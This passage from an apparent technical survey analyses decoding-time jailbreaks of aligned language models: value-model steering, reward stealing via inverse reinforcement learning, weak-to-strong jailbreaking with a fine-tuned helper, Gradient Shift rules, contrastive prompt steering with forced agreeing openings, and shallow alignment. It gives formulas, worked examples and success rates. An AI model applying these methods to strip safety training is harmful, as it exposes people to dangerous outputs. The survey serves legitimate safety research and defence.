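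$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha\,[\,\hat V(s,v) - \bar V(s)\,]$$

$\hat V(s,v)$ is the predicted harm after appending token $v$, and $\bar V(s)$ is its average over the candidate tokens. Adding predicted harm to the logits is equivalent to subtracting predicted safety. Wang and colleagues subtract the average for stability, which doesn't change the odds between candidates.

With the earlier logits of 5 for "Sorry", 2 for "Here" and 1 for "The", suppose the value model predicts harm scores of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.45. Subtracting the average score of 0.43 from each, multiplying by α = 6 and adding the results to the logits gives 2.7, 4.2 and 1.1. The probability of "Sorry" falls from 93.6% to about 18%, and "Here" rises to about 79%. "Here" overtakes "Sorry" once α passes 4, which is the difference between their logits (3) divided by the difference between their harm scores (0.75).

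The implicit reward's token-by-token formula leaves out what could follow each token. The value model looks ahead, but it only partly corrects this weakness. Multiplying the probability of each whole response by $e^{\alpha C}$ would require weighting each token by the average of $e^{\alpha C}$ over its possible continuations. Jailbreak Value Decoding instead uses $e^{\alpha V}$, which applies the exponential to the average score.

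The difference matters when an opening's outcome is uncertain. Suppose one opening always leads to a score of 0.5 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have a value of 0.5, so at α = 2 the attack multiplies both openings' weights by 2.7, but the exact multiplier for the uncertain opening is 4.2. The value model was also trained on responses written without steering, so it predicts the score that would result if the attacker stopped steering after the next token.

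### Results in three chat formats

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three aligned models from 2023, using 1,128 harmful questions, each in three plain-text formats. The first format labels the question "human" and the response "assistant", the second keeps the human label but marks the response as an "answer", and the third has only the answer label. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with and without steering, counting only responses that gave concrete guidance.

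| Labels in the prompt | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-chat 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and assistant | 12.9% → 98.7% | 0.9% → 1.1% | 10.3% → 30.3% |
| Human and answer | 60.7% → 96.6% | 6.6% → 28.1% | 24.3% → 50.3% |
| Answer only | 50.4% → 96.6% | 19.9% → 39.2% | 57.7% → 68.1% |

Vicuna's safety training gave little protection in any format. Wang and colleagues found that Vicuna usually continued with a harmful answer once the value model had steered it into starting a numbered list.

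For Llama-2-chat, the paper's abstract reports the 39.2% ASR from the bottom row. About half of that comes from removing the labels that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant, though a reader who sees only the 39.2% might credit all of it to the value model. Without steering, moving from the top format to the bottom one raised the ASR by 19 percentage points. Steering added another 19 points in the bottom format but only 0.2 in the top format.

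The attack was much better at preventing refusals than at producing answers. With human and answer labels, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 45.4% to 3.5%, but only 50.3% of its responses gave concrete guidance, so at least 46% neither refused nor helped. For Llama-2-chat in the same format, that share was at least 50%.

Several choices probably inflate these figures somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained the value model on responses from two different sources and reported whichever gave the better result. The 28.1% for Llama-2-chat comes from a higher steering strength than they list for that model; the listed strength gave an ASR of 22.9%. They also counted a concrete answer as a success whether or not it was true. One of their examples gives an exact figure for a private person's debt, which the model is unlikely to have known. However, the judge was a different model from the one that supplied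 the training scores, so the value model could not succeed merely by exploiting that scorer's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also used the steered text to attack image-reading versions of the models. They added noise to an image and trained the noise to make each version produce similar text. For the version built on Llama-2-chat, the ASR on 40 harmful instructions was 77.0%, compared with 16.5% when they trained the noise on human-written harmful text. Noise trained on one model worked poorly on the other, with an ASR of 8.3% for Llama-2-chat and 21.0% for Vicuna.

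### What limits the steering

The value model can only choose among tokens that the target has already ranked highly. If every candidate leads to a refusal, steering more strongly will not help. This restriction keeps the text close to what the target would naturally write, but it may not protect the target much. Wang, Hu and Wagner followed existing harmful responses token by token and found that, for several aligned models, more than 85% of the next tokens were among the model's top five. That figure is weaker evidence of risk than it seems, because most words in a response are easy to predict from the words before them, and the few tokens outside the top five may be the ones that decide whether the model complies.

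Strong steering damages the text. On some questions, Llama-2-chat's output became unreadable before it became harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is properly defended against those questions, because no readable harmful answer lies near its normal output. That seems reasonable, although a poor value model would produce the same result.

A value model is also reliable only on text similar to its training data. For Llama-2-chat and Mistral, training on the target's own responses worked better than training on responses from an existing dataset, while for Vicuna both worked. Wang and colleagues tried three models as the starting point for the value model, and the target itself worked best. Steering worsens this problem because each altered token moves the response further from the training examples, so the predictions become less reliable just as the attack relies on them more.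 Mistakes in the scorer of finished responses also carry over to the value model, which has no other source of information about harm.

### A reward recovered from refusals

Not all later attacks use a safety score. Wang, Hu and Wagner trained a small network that reads the target model's log-probabilities and outputs a correction for each token, without estimating a reward. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that reads the unfinished response, but only to decide when to apply such a correction and how strongly.

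*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent case of subtracting an explicit safety reward. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. An aligned model responds to harmful prompts, mostly with refusals, and a second language model writes its own responses to such prompts. A reward model and the second model then train against each other, the reward model to score the aligned model's responses higher and the second model to raise its own score. The attacker then subtracts α times the learned reward from the target model's log-probabilities.

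Qian and colleagues also reduce α for tokens that barely change the reward. If adding a token changes the reward by $m$, they multiply α by $1 - e^{-|m|}$. A change of 0.1 gives about 10% of the full strength and a change of 2 gives about 86%, so the attack has little effect on most ordinary words.

This reward model learns from whole responses, so it is not a value model. Qian and colleagues apply it to partial responses by assuming that the total reward is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. The proof about arbitrary scores is a reason to avoid this. The scores for partial responses may still be fairly reliable for detecting refusals, because refusals are easy to recognise from their first few words.

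Training the reward model against a second model that keeps improving seems to make the attack more effective. When Qian and colleagues used a fixed second model instead, the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85.2% to 74.8% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the average severity of the responses fell from 3.01 to 1.59 on a scale of 1 to 5. They attribute this to the reward model's blind spots, which training against a fixed model doesn't expose and which then affect steering.

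A reward learned from Llama 3.1 8B also worked on models from other families, but the success rates may overstate the harm because Qian and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 48.5% of AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 17.3% for a version of emulated disalignment. The average severity was only 1.24, barely above the minimum, so most of the responses counted as successes probably contained little harm. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of requests, with a severity of 2.29, which is stronger evidence that the reward transfers to a larger model of the same family.

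The trade-off between harmfulness and readability remained. On Qwen2.5 14B, a fourfold increase in steering strength raised a separate harmfulness score from 0.32 to 1.89. It also raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, from 7.5 to 32.6. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same increase raised perplexity only from 17.1 to 21.5.

### Explicit and implicit rewards compared

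| | Implicit reward | Explicit value model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must train | Nothing, if a base model and an aligned model are available | The value model, using a scorer for finished responses |
| Work per token | One step of each of two models | One step of the target, plus one value-model step for each candidate |
| Base model | Required | Not required |
| Vocabulary | The two models must share one | The value model can have its own |
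| What the reward covers | Everything that alignment changed | Whatever the scorer treats as harm |

The computation per token depends mainly on the size of the value model. If it is as large as the target, as it was for Llama-2-chat, scoring ten candidates takes roughly ten times as much computation as the target's own step. Qian and colleagues put the total computation at 2.25 times that of ordinary decoding when the reward model is an eighth of the target's size. Scoring the candidates in parallel makes the delay smaller than the amount of computation suggests.

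Neither kind of reward is clearly more effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qian and colleagues' attack and emulated disalignment both had an ASR of 85.2% on AdvBench, though the explicit reward produced more severe responses (3.01 against 2.64). The comparison somewhat disadvantages the implicit reward, because Qian and colleagues took it from a pair of smaller models rather than from the target and its own base model.

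An explicit reward is therefore most useful to an attacker who lacks a matching base model. Qian and colleagues used a base model as the second language model in training, but they got nearly the same result (83.2%) with two aligned models, one stricter than the other. Training their reward model took about 14 minutes on one high-end graphics card, and they used the same reward for every request and target. Withholding a base model would do little to stop this kind of attack. Restricting access to token probabilities would do more, since the attacker can learn the reward from text alone but needs the target's probabilities to apply it.

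## Steering with smaller models or contrasting prompts

An attacker without the target's base model or a trained reward can compute the correction from two much smaller models, or from the target itself under two different system prompts. In both cases, the attacker subtracts one set of log-probabilities from another. Contrastive decoding uses the same subtraction to improve ordinary text, and the attacks share one of its weaknesses.

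### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves and drifting off topic. Small models make these mistakes more often than large ones, so a token that a small model favours much more than a large one does is probably a bad choice. The method gives each token this score and searches for text with a high total:

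$$\log p_{\mathrm{large}}(v) - \log p_{\mathrm{small}}(v)$$

Human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method.

On its own, the score is unreliable for rare tokens. In one example, the large model gave a meaningless token a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. Neither model was likely to write it, but the ratio of about 37,500 gave it the highest score. The right token can also score too low. When both models give it a probability close to 1, as with the second half of "unicorn", its score is close to zero. Li and colleagues corrected both errors by considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice, as measured by the large model.

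### When the difference is an implicit reward

The score has the same form as the implicit reward. The algebra that derives a reward from a fine-tuned model and its base works for any two models with the same vocabulary, even if neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. Rafailov and colleagues proved a similar result for single tokens, but they warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

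The difference between the two models' logits equals a reward learned in training only if that training turned one model into the other, and otherwise it just resembles such a reward.

| Subtraction | How the two are related | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model minus its base model | Developers trained the first from the second | The implicit reward of alignment |
| Small aligned model minus a helper fine-tuned from it | An attacker trained the second from the first | The reverse of what the harmful fine-tuning taught |
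| Large model minus small model | Developers trained them separately | Mostly the effect of size |
| Restrictive prompt minus permissive prompt | They are the same model | How strongly the text points to one prompt over the other |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If a reader doesn't know which of the two prompts produced a response, the difference in its log-probability under the two prompts is exactly how much the response should change the reader's log-odds between them.

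The attacks also apply the difference to a third model, the target. Mitchell and colleagues did this for harmless purposes, adding the effect of fine-tuning a small model to a large base model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the result as the solution to a KL-penalised problem that starts from the new model and keeps the old pair's reward. For whole responses, subtracting a small pair's implicit reward from a target is therefore an exact way to reverse the small pair's reward. It may not be an exact way to undo the target's own safety training:

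$$\log p_{\mathrm{target}} - \hat r_{\mathrm{small}} = \log p_{\mathrm{target's\ base}} + (\hat r_{\mathrm{target}} - \hat r_{\mathrm{small}})$$

Where alignment changed the target model more than it changed the small model, some of that change remains after the subtraction. A larger α can remove all of it only if the two models' rewards are proportional.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of how well the rewards match across model sizes. The method adds the difference between the logits of the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B to the logits of the 70B base model. On prompts that invite the model to continue a list of hateful statements, toxic output fell from 67.4% to 0.0%, the same as for the aligned 70B model. On school-level arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about halfway to the aligned model's 51.8%. So within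 this family, the tendency to decline hateful requests transferred between sizes much better than skill at arithmetic did. This helps an attacker, who mainly needs to transfer the tendency to comply.

### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Zhao and colleagues use three models: the target, a small aligned model, and a helper model without refusals. At each token, the attack adds α times the difference between the two small models to the target's log-probabilities:

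$$\log p'(v) = \log p_{\mathrm{target}}(v) + \alpha\,[\log p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v) - \log p_{\mathrm{small}}(v)] + \text{constant}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{small}}$ is the small aligned model's probability, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding the helper's log-probability minus the small aligned model's is the same as subtracting a safety reward equal to the small aligned model's log-probability minus the helper's.

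In an invented example, the target gives "Sorry", "Here" and "The" probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2%. The small aligned model gives them 80%, 15% and 5%, and the helper gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. At α = 1, the attack multiplies the target's probability for "Sorry" by 10/80, or 0.125, for "Here" by about 4.67, and for "The" by 4. After rescaling, the probabilities are 27.1%, 54.3% and 18.6%. Setting α to 2 squares each factor, which lowers the rescaled probability of "Sorry" to 1.0%.

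Attack success depends heavily on the choice of helper. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two aligned Llama 2 models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Target and test set | No attack | Small base model as helper | Helper fine-tuned on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, AdvBench | 1.3% | 39.8% | 99.4% |
| 70B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 35.7% | 99.2% |
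| 13B, MaliciousInstruct | 1.0% | 37.0% | 99.0% |
| 70B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.0% | 35.0% | 100.0% |

The ASR above 99% that Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract depends on a helper trained to answer harmful questions. With an ordinary base model as the helper, the attack succeeded on 36–40% of AdvBench requests, probably because a base model differs from an aligned one in much more than refusals. The fine-tuned helper started as the small aligned model, so the two differ mostly in whether they refuse or comply. The attacker doesn't have to train the large target, but still has to train the small helper or find one that somebody else has trained.

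These ASR figures are rough because Zhao and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Their harmfulness ratings suggest errors in both directions. When they only searched for the sampling temperature that worked best against the 70B model, the ASR was 80.3%, but GPT-4 rated the responses an average of only 1.75 on a scale of 1 to 5. With a base model as helper against the 13B target, the ASR was 39.8% and the average rating was 3.44. If the other 60% were refusals rated 1, the average could not have exceeded 2.6. Either some harmful answers contained a refusal phrase and were counted as failures, or the ratings covered an unrepresentative set of responses.

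Even so, the fine-tuned helpers also led to high harmfulness ratings, so the attack's success is not just an artefact of the phrase list. The attack also worked on other models. With an 8B helper, Llama 3 70B had an ASR of over 95% on MaliciousInstruct. A 1.3B helper still produced an ASR of 74.0% on Llama 2 70B. On 200 questions translated into French, the attack raised the 13B target's ASR from 38.0% to 95.0%. Some other results are less informative. InternLM 20B, for instance, already had an ASR of 92.1% without any attack.

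Running two 7B models alongside a 70B target adds about 20% to the computation, and two 1.3B models add less than 4%. All three models need the same vocabulary, unless the attacker converts their predictions into bytes. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) tested this byte-level steering on harmless tasks. A large base model steered by a small tuned model and the small model's base version did better than either the large model or the small tuned model alone.

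Some steering is possible even with very limited access to a model's probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events using only the five highest log-probabilities at each step.

### Gradient Shift

Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, asked why simple arithmetic on logits should undo alignment, and whether another rule would do it better. They treat each model's output as a forecast of the next token, and alignment as a distortion of that forecast. The attacker wants to forecast the token that would have come next before the target was aligned. The helper is less capable than the target, but its forecast is undistorted. The attacker estimates the distortion by comparing the helper with the small aligned model, then removes it from the target's forecast. Lu and colleagues present this as a modelling choice and don't claim that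 alignment really works this way.

The best way to remove the distortion depends on how one penalises a bad forecast. A proper loss is a penalty that forecasters keep lowest on average by reporting the true probabilities. Each proper loss has a convex function $G$ behind it, and the Gradient Shift rule does its arithmetic on the gradients of $G$:

$$\nabla G(p^*) = \nabla G(p_{\mathrm{target}}) + \nabla G(p_{\mathrm{helper}}) - \nabla G(p_{\mathrm{small}})$$

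The attacker solves this for $p^*$ and, if the result is not a valid set of probabilities, takes the nearest valid one.

The cross-entropy loss, which developers use to train language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the token that occurred. Its $G$ is $\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, and the gradient for each token is $\ln p(v) + 1$. Substituting this into the rule, exponentiating and rescaling gives the multiplicative rule:

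$$p^*(v) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{target}}(v)\; p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{small}}(v)}$$

This is weak-to-strong jailbreaking with α = 1. The quadratic loss instead penalises the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. Its $G$ is $\sum_v p(v)^2$, and the gradient for each token is $2p(v)$. Dividing by two gives the additive rule:

$$p^*(v) = \max\left(0,\; p_{\mathrm{target}}(v) + p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v) - p_{\mathrm{small}}(v) - \tau\right)$$

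The sums can be negative for some tokens. The rule sets those to zero and subtracts the same small amount $\tau$ from the others so that the total is still one.

The multiplicative rule has the same trouble with rare tokens as contrastive decoding, because it divides by a probability that may be tiny. The additive rule avoids this, because a difference between two tiny probabilities is also tiny. But it can suppress refusals too weakly, because it lowers a token's probability by at most the probability that the small aligned model gave that token, before any adjustment by $\tau$. For example, if the target refuses with a probability of 93% and the small aligned model with 50%, the probability of a refusal stays at 43% or more when no adjustment is needed, even if the helper never refuses.

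Lu and colleagues' hybrid rule uses multiplication to suppress tokens and addition to promote them:

$$p^*(v) = \begin{cases} p_{\mathrm{target}}(v)\,\dfrac{p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{small}}(v)} & \text{if } p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v) < p_{\mathrm{small}}(v) \\[2ex] p_{\mathrm{target}}(v) + \epsilon\,[\,p_{\mathrm{helper}}(v) - p_{\mathrm{small}}(v)\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one.

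To compare the rules, suppose the earlier example has a fourth token, a meaningless fragment. The target gives it a probability of 0.01%, the helper 0.1% and the small aligned model 0.00001%. We lower the probability of "The" slightly to make room.

| Token | Target alone | Multiplicative | Additive | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 93.0% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 11.6% |
| "Here" | 5.0% | 16.3% | 60.0% | 68.9% |
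| "The" | 1.99% | 5.5% | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| Fragment | 0.01% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The fragment becomes the most likely choice under the multiplicative rule because the two small models' probabilities for it differ by a factor of 10,000, though all three models assign it a very low probability. Under the other two rules, its probability is about 0.1%. An attacker could also prevent this problem by discarding unlikely tokens before applying the multiplicative rule, as Li and colleagues did.

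### What the guarantee covers

Lu and colleagues prove that the Gradient Shift rule improves the target's forecast under two assumptions. First, the helper has to be calibrated: whenever it gives a particular forecast, the tokens that would have come next before alignment must occur with those frequencies. Second, the small aligned model's forecast has to equal the average of the target's forecasts over all the occasions on which the helper gives the same forecast. Then

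$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(p_{\mathrm{target}}, Y) - \ell(p^*, Y)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,D_G(p_{\mathrm{helper}}, p_{\mathrm{small}})\,]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the token that would have come next before alignment, and $D_G$ is a distance measure that depends on $G$. When $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D_G$ is the KL divergence. The average loss therefore falls by at least the average distance between the two small models, and no other rule can guarantee a larger improvement. The printed theorem has the two losses in the wrong order, which would mean the rule makes forecasts worse, but the paper's definition of the objective and its proof use the order shown here.

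The worst case for this bound occurs when the target always makes the same forecast as the small aligned model. All three rules then return exactly the helper's forecast. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over the target, but not over the helper.

Real helpers don't satisfy the assumptions. The red-teaming helpers were small models altered to stop refusing, and such a model's predictions can differ from those of a model before alignment. Lu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors in the small models. The guaranteed improvement shrinks as the errors grow, and can become negative if they are large enough. Their proof that the hybrid is optimal covers only a two-token vocabulary under cross-entropy loss. The theorem is about predicting single tokens, so it doesn't show whether a whole response will be harmful or useful.

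The case for the hybrid therefore depends mainly on experiments. Lu and colleagues used 200 requests from each of two standard sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, against Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. The latter is an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and has had more elaborate safety training. On gpt-oss-120b, the hybrid's ASR reached that of the helper, a 20B model. Every other rule stayed below 30%, including a version of weak-to-strong jailbreaking that steers only the opening tokens. On Llama 3.3, the hybrid was generally competitive with the other rules but had no comparable lead.

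Part of this difference may arise because the target is nearly certain to refuse. Suppose the probability of refusal is 99.99% for the target, 90% for the small aligned model and 5% for the helper. The multiplicative rule leaves the probability at 98.3%, because it can only scale up the target's 0.01% chance of complying. The additive rule lowers it to 15.0% and the hybrid to 5.6%. If a long chain of reasoning offers ten separate chances to refuse, with these probabilities each time, the additive rule avoids refusal at all ten about 20% of the time and the hybrid about 56%.

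In this example, however, almost all of the hybrid's probability of complying comes from the helper. An attacker could reach the helper's ASR by sending the request directly to the helper. The combination is worth the trouble only if its answers are better than the helper's.

### What the target adds to the helper

At α = 1, the terms in weak-to-strong jailbreaking can go in a different order:

$$\log p_{\mathrm{helper}} + (\log p_{\mathrm{target}} - \log p_{\mathrm{small}})$$

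Liu, Han and colleagues point out that their own method can be regrouped in the same way, as the helper plus a contrastive-decoding score, which is the difference between the large aligned target and a small aligned model. The target therefore affects the output only where it differs from the small aligned model. Ideally, these differences reflect the larger model's greater knowledge, but they could also include a stronger tendency to refuse.

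The attack success rate (ASR) is a weak measure of the target's contribution, since Zhao and colleagues' 7B helper succeeded on 96.5% of AdvBench requests by itself. The harmfulness scores are more informative, but they can only be compared within a row. GPT-4 rated the responses on the first two test sets from 1 to 5, while a reward model scored the other two on a different scale.

| Test set | Helper alone | 13B target with helper | 70B target with helper |
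|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.47 | 3.84 | 4.07 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 3.66 | 4.09 | 4.22 |
| SALAD-Bench | 2.29 | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| SORRY-Bench | 2.37 | 2.82 | 2.97 |

The scores rise with the size of the target on all four sets, which suggests that the target contributes to them. However, the first two comparisons used an α above 1, and Zhao and colleagues found that increasing α makes the output more harmful. Part of the improvement over the helper could therefore come from exaggerating the difference between the two small models. Running the attack with the small aligned model as its own target would be a useful control. At α = 1 this would reproduce the helper exactly, and higher values would show the effect of exaggeration without a larger model. The improvement from the 13B target to the 70B target is smaller, but exaggeration is less likely to explain it.

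Zhao and colleagues also measured how similar the attacked models' responses were to the helper's. BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences in which 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.16 and 0.21. Because scores above 0.3 usually indicate reasonable similarity in translation, they conclude that the attacked models don't simply copy the helper. The scores support this for wording, but a measure of similarity in meaning, also with a maximum of 1, was between 0.79 and 0.87, so the responses may make much the same points in different words. Responses to the same question tend to be similar in meaning anyway, so interpreting this figure would require a comparison with an independent model's answers. The similarity was also nearly the same for both targets. On AdvBench, BLEU was 0.17 for the 13B model and 0.16 for the 70B model, which is about five times as large.

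Harmless uses of the same arithmetic suggest that the large model's contribution depends on the task. Mitchell and colleagues found that combining a large base model with a small tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from tuning the large model itself. The combination needed to change the small model's predictions at only a few points in a response. Liu, Han and colleagues also got better answers to trivia questions this way, but in programming the larger model often added nothing. In one test, a 7B model tuned on code solved 68.9% of the problems alone, 65.7% when combined with a 13B base model, and 70.7% with a 70B one. On a second test, the small model did better alone than with either.

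An attacker might therefore gain more from a large target when a request depends on facts than when it depends on a specialised skill the helper already has. Mathematics problems are a better test of this than harmfulness scores because their answers can be checked. They are discussed further in the comparison with adversarial suffixes.

### Contrasting two prompts on one model

Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, dispense with the helper. Their attack, Contrastive Logit Steering, runs the target three times at each step, under a neutral system prompt, a permissive one that tells the model to ignore its safety rules, and a restrictive one that tells it to refuse anything harmful. It then combines the three sets of logits:

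$$z' = z_{\mathrm{neutral}} + \alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{permissive}} - z_{\mathrm{restrictive}})$$

Like the two-prompt baseline for emulated disalignment, this method needs no second model and no training. However, each token takes about three times the usual computation, whereas small helper models add only a little to the computation a large target model already needs.

Ratnakar and Vats tested seven open models on AdvBench at whole-number values of α from −5 to 5, where negative values steer towards refusal. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful and rated its coherence out of 5. They chose this judge by comparing candidates with 100 human labels. For Gemma 3 12B, the ASR rose from 34% without steering to 98% at α = 1. Coherence fell from 3.74 to 2.14 by α = 5. The ASR could rise almost no further after α = 1, so stronger steering mainly made the text worse. The 3B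 and 8B Llama models needed somewhat stronger steering, but their ASR passed 90% while coherence was still above 3.

Coherence declines because the two prompts also change tone and word choice, and α magnifies those differences too. If an ordinary word's logit is half a point higher under the permissive prompt, the attack multiplies its odds by about 1.6 at α = 1 and by about 12 at α = 5. The coherence score probably understates the damage, since the judge was told to rate readability and ignore content, so a fluent response full of mistakes would score well.

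Qwen 2.5 7B seemed harder to steer, with an ASR of 68.5% at α = 5, compared with over 96% for the Llama models. Ratnakar and Vats link this to where in the network activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to differ, which was about 40% of the way through Qwen 2.5 but only in the last layers of Llama 3.1. They suggest that an early decision is more entangled with the rest of the model's processing, so a correction to the logits is less able to undo it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they measured it in few models and did not separate the effects of architecture and training. The resistance also seems to depend on the requests. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the same Qwen model's ASR reached 90% at a lower α.

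It is also unclear how much of the attack's success comes from steering the logits, because the attack also forces the response to begin with an agreeing word before sampling starts. Ratnakar and Vats added this step because a model's first few tokens could otherwise commit it to a refusal even under strong steering. They told the judge to disregard an agreeing opening if the rest of the response refused, so the word alone doesn't count as a success. But the word may still make the model much more likely to continue with a harmful answer.

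Forcing the first word may have a large effect even without steering. At α = 0 the formula leaves the neutral logits unchanged, yet the ASR was 34% for Gemma 3 12B and 68.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Those rates are high for aligned models given plain requests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on AdvBench, the unattacked Llama 2 models had an ASR of about 1% or less. Ratnakar and Vats don't say whether they forced the first word at α = 0. If they did, that word might account for most of the attack's success on Llama 3.3, and steering could have added at most 31 percentage points.

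The same uncertainty affects their comparison with an attack that removes a refusal direction from the model's activations. Contrastive Logit Steering had an ASR of 73% on Llama 2, against 22.6% for the activation attack, and they conclude that the refusal signal is concentrated at the output. The forced word could explain some of that gap. Separating the two effects would require testing the word and the steering each on its own.

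## Why the first few tokens decide whether a model refuses

A single forced word could have a large effect if safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this hypothesis in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called the problem shallow safety alignment. If they are right, an attacker only has to steer the opening, because an aligned model then continues a harmful answer much as its base model would.

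The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make harmful responses rare by lowering either the chance that the model opens by agreeing or the chance that an agreeing response is harmful. Suppose a base model agrees to help 60% of the time and half of those responses are harmful, or 30% overall. Cutting the chance of an agreeing opening to 0.1% lowers the total to 0.05%, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker forces the opening, half of the responses are still harmful.

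### Evidence that alignment is shallow

Qi and colleagues first showed that this shortcut is available, because even a model with no safety training rarely gives a harmful response once it has started to refuse. They gave base models 330 harmful instructions, with and without a refusal supplied as the start of the response. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the Llama 2 7B base model's responses harmful when no opening was supplied, and 2.1% when each response started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the same words lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

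To see whether aligned models rely on the shortcut, they fed the same harmful answers to an aligned model and its base model and compared the two models' predictions at each position $k$:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{align}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\, \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

This KL divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones in both Llama 2 and Gemma. The logarithm in the formula is the implicit reward of token $v$, so $D_k$ is the average implicit reward under the aligned model. Where $D_k$ is close to zero, subtracting the reward changes little. The attack therefore mostly changes the first few tokens, even though it applies the same formula at every token.

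Zhao and colleagues found the same decline, averaged over 500 samples, between aligned Llama 2 models and a version fine-tuned to comply. These models' top-ranked tokens also overlapped more as the answer proceeded. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the correction from the small models therefore fades during the answer, and the target model's own predictions increasingly determine the output.

A falling divergence is not conclusive, because a longer shared text usually leaves fewer plausible next words, which makes any two models' predictions more alike. Prefilling is a more direct test. Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-chat 7B's responses with the first tokens of an existing harmful answer to the same request. Five tokens gave an ASR of 42.1%, and 40 tokens raised it only to 57.0%.

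They also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens, the same examples raised it only to 4.6%. Protecting the opening tokens preserved most refusals, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Ordinary training data seldom covers refusals at later positions, because people who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model wrote itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning for training to penalise.

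Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason, based on gradients, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. With cross-entropy loss, training raises the logit of the correct next token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, but gives the next token 90% once the refusal has begun. The logit increases are then proportional to 0.95 for the first token and 0.10 for the second, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

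Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions for both refusals and harmful answers, but it levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the push is about half its maximum. The argument explains why training changes the first tokens more than later ones, but it doesn't show that training leaves the later ones unchanged.

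### The refusal–affirmation logit gap

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, reduce the decision at the first token to one number. They list tokens that typically begin refusals and tokens that typically begin agreement, then subtract the highest logit in the second list from the highest logit in the first:

$$\Delta = \max_{v \in \mathrm{refusal}} z_v \;-\; \max_{v \in \mathrm{agreement}} z_v$$

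A positive gap means the best refusal token scores higher than the best agreeing token. The work began as a method for building adversarial suffixes, and the current version presents the gap as a diagnostic for how firmly a model refuses at the first token.

The gap was wider in the aligned model than in its base model for 97.5–99.8% of the 520 AdvBench requests, depending on the model family. The table gives the median gaps.

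| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.4 | +14.8 |

A gap of 1.5 gives the leading refusal token odds of about 4.5 to 1 over the leading agreeing token, and a gap of 12.7 gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Comparisons between model families are less reliable, because the scale of the gap depends on how each model divides text into tokens. In their discussion, Li and Liu describe the gap as largest in Qwen and smallest in Llama, which doesn't match these medians.

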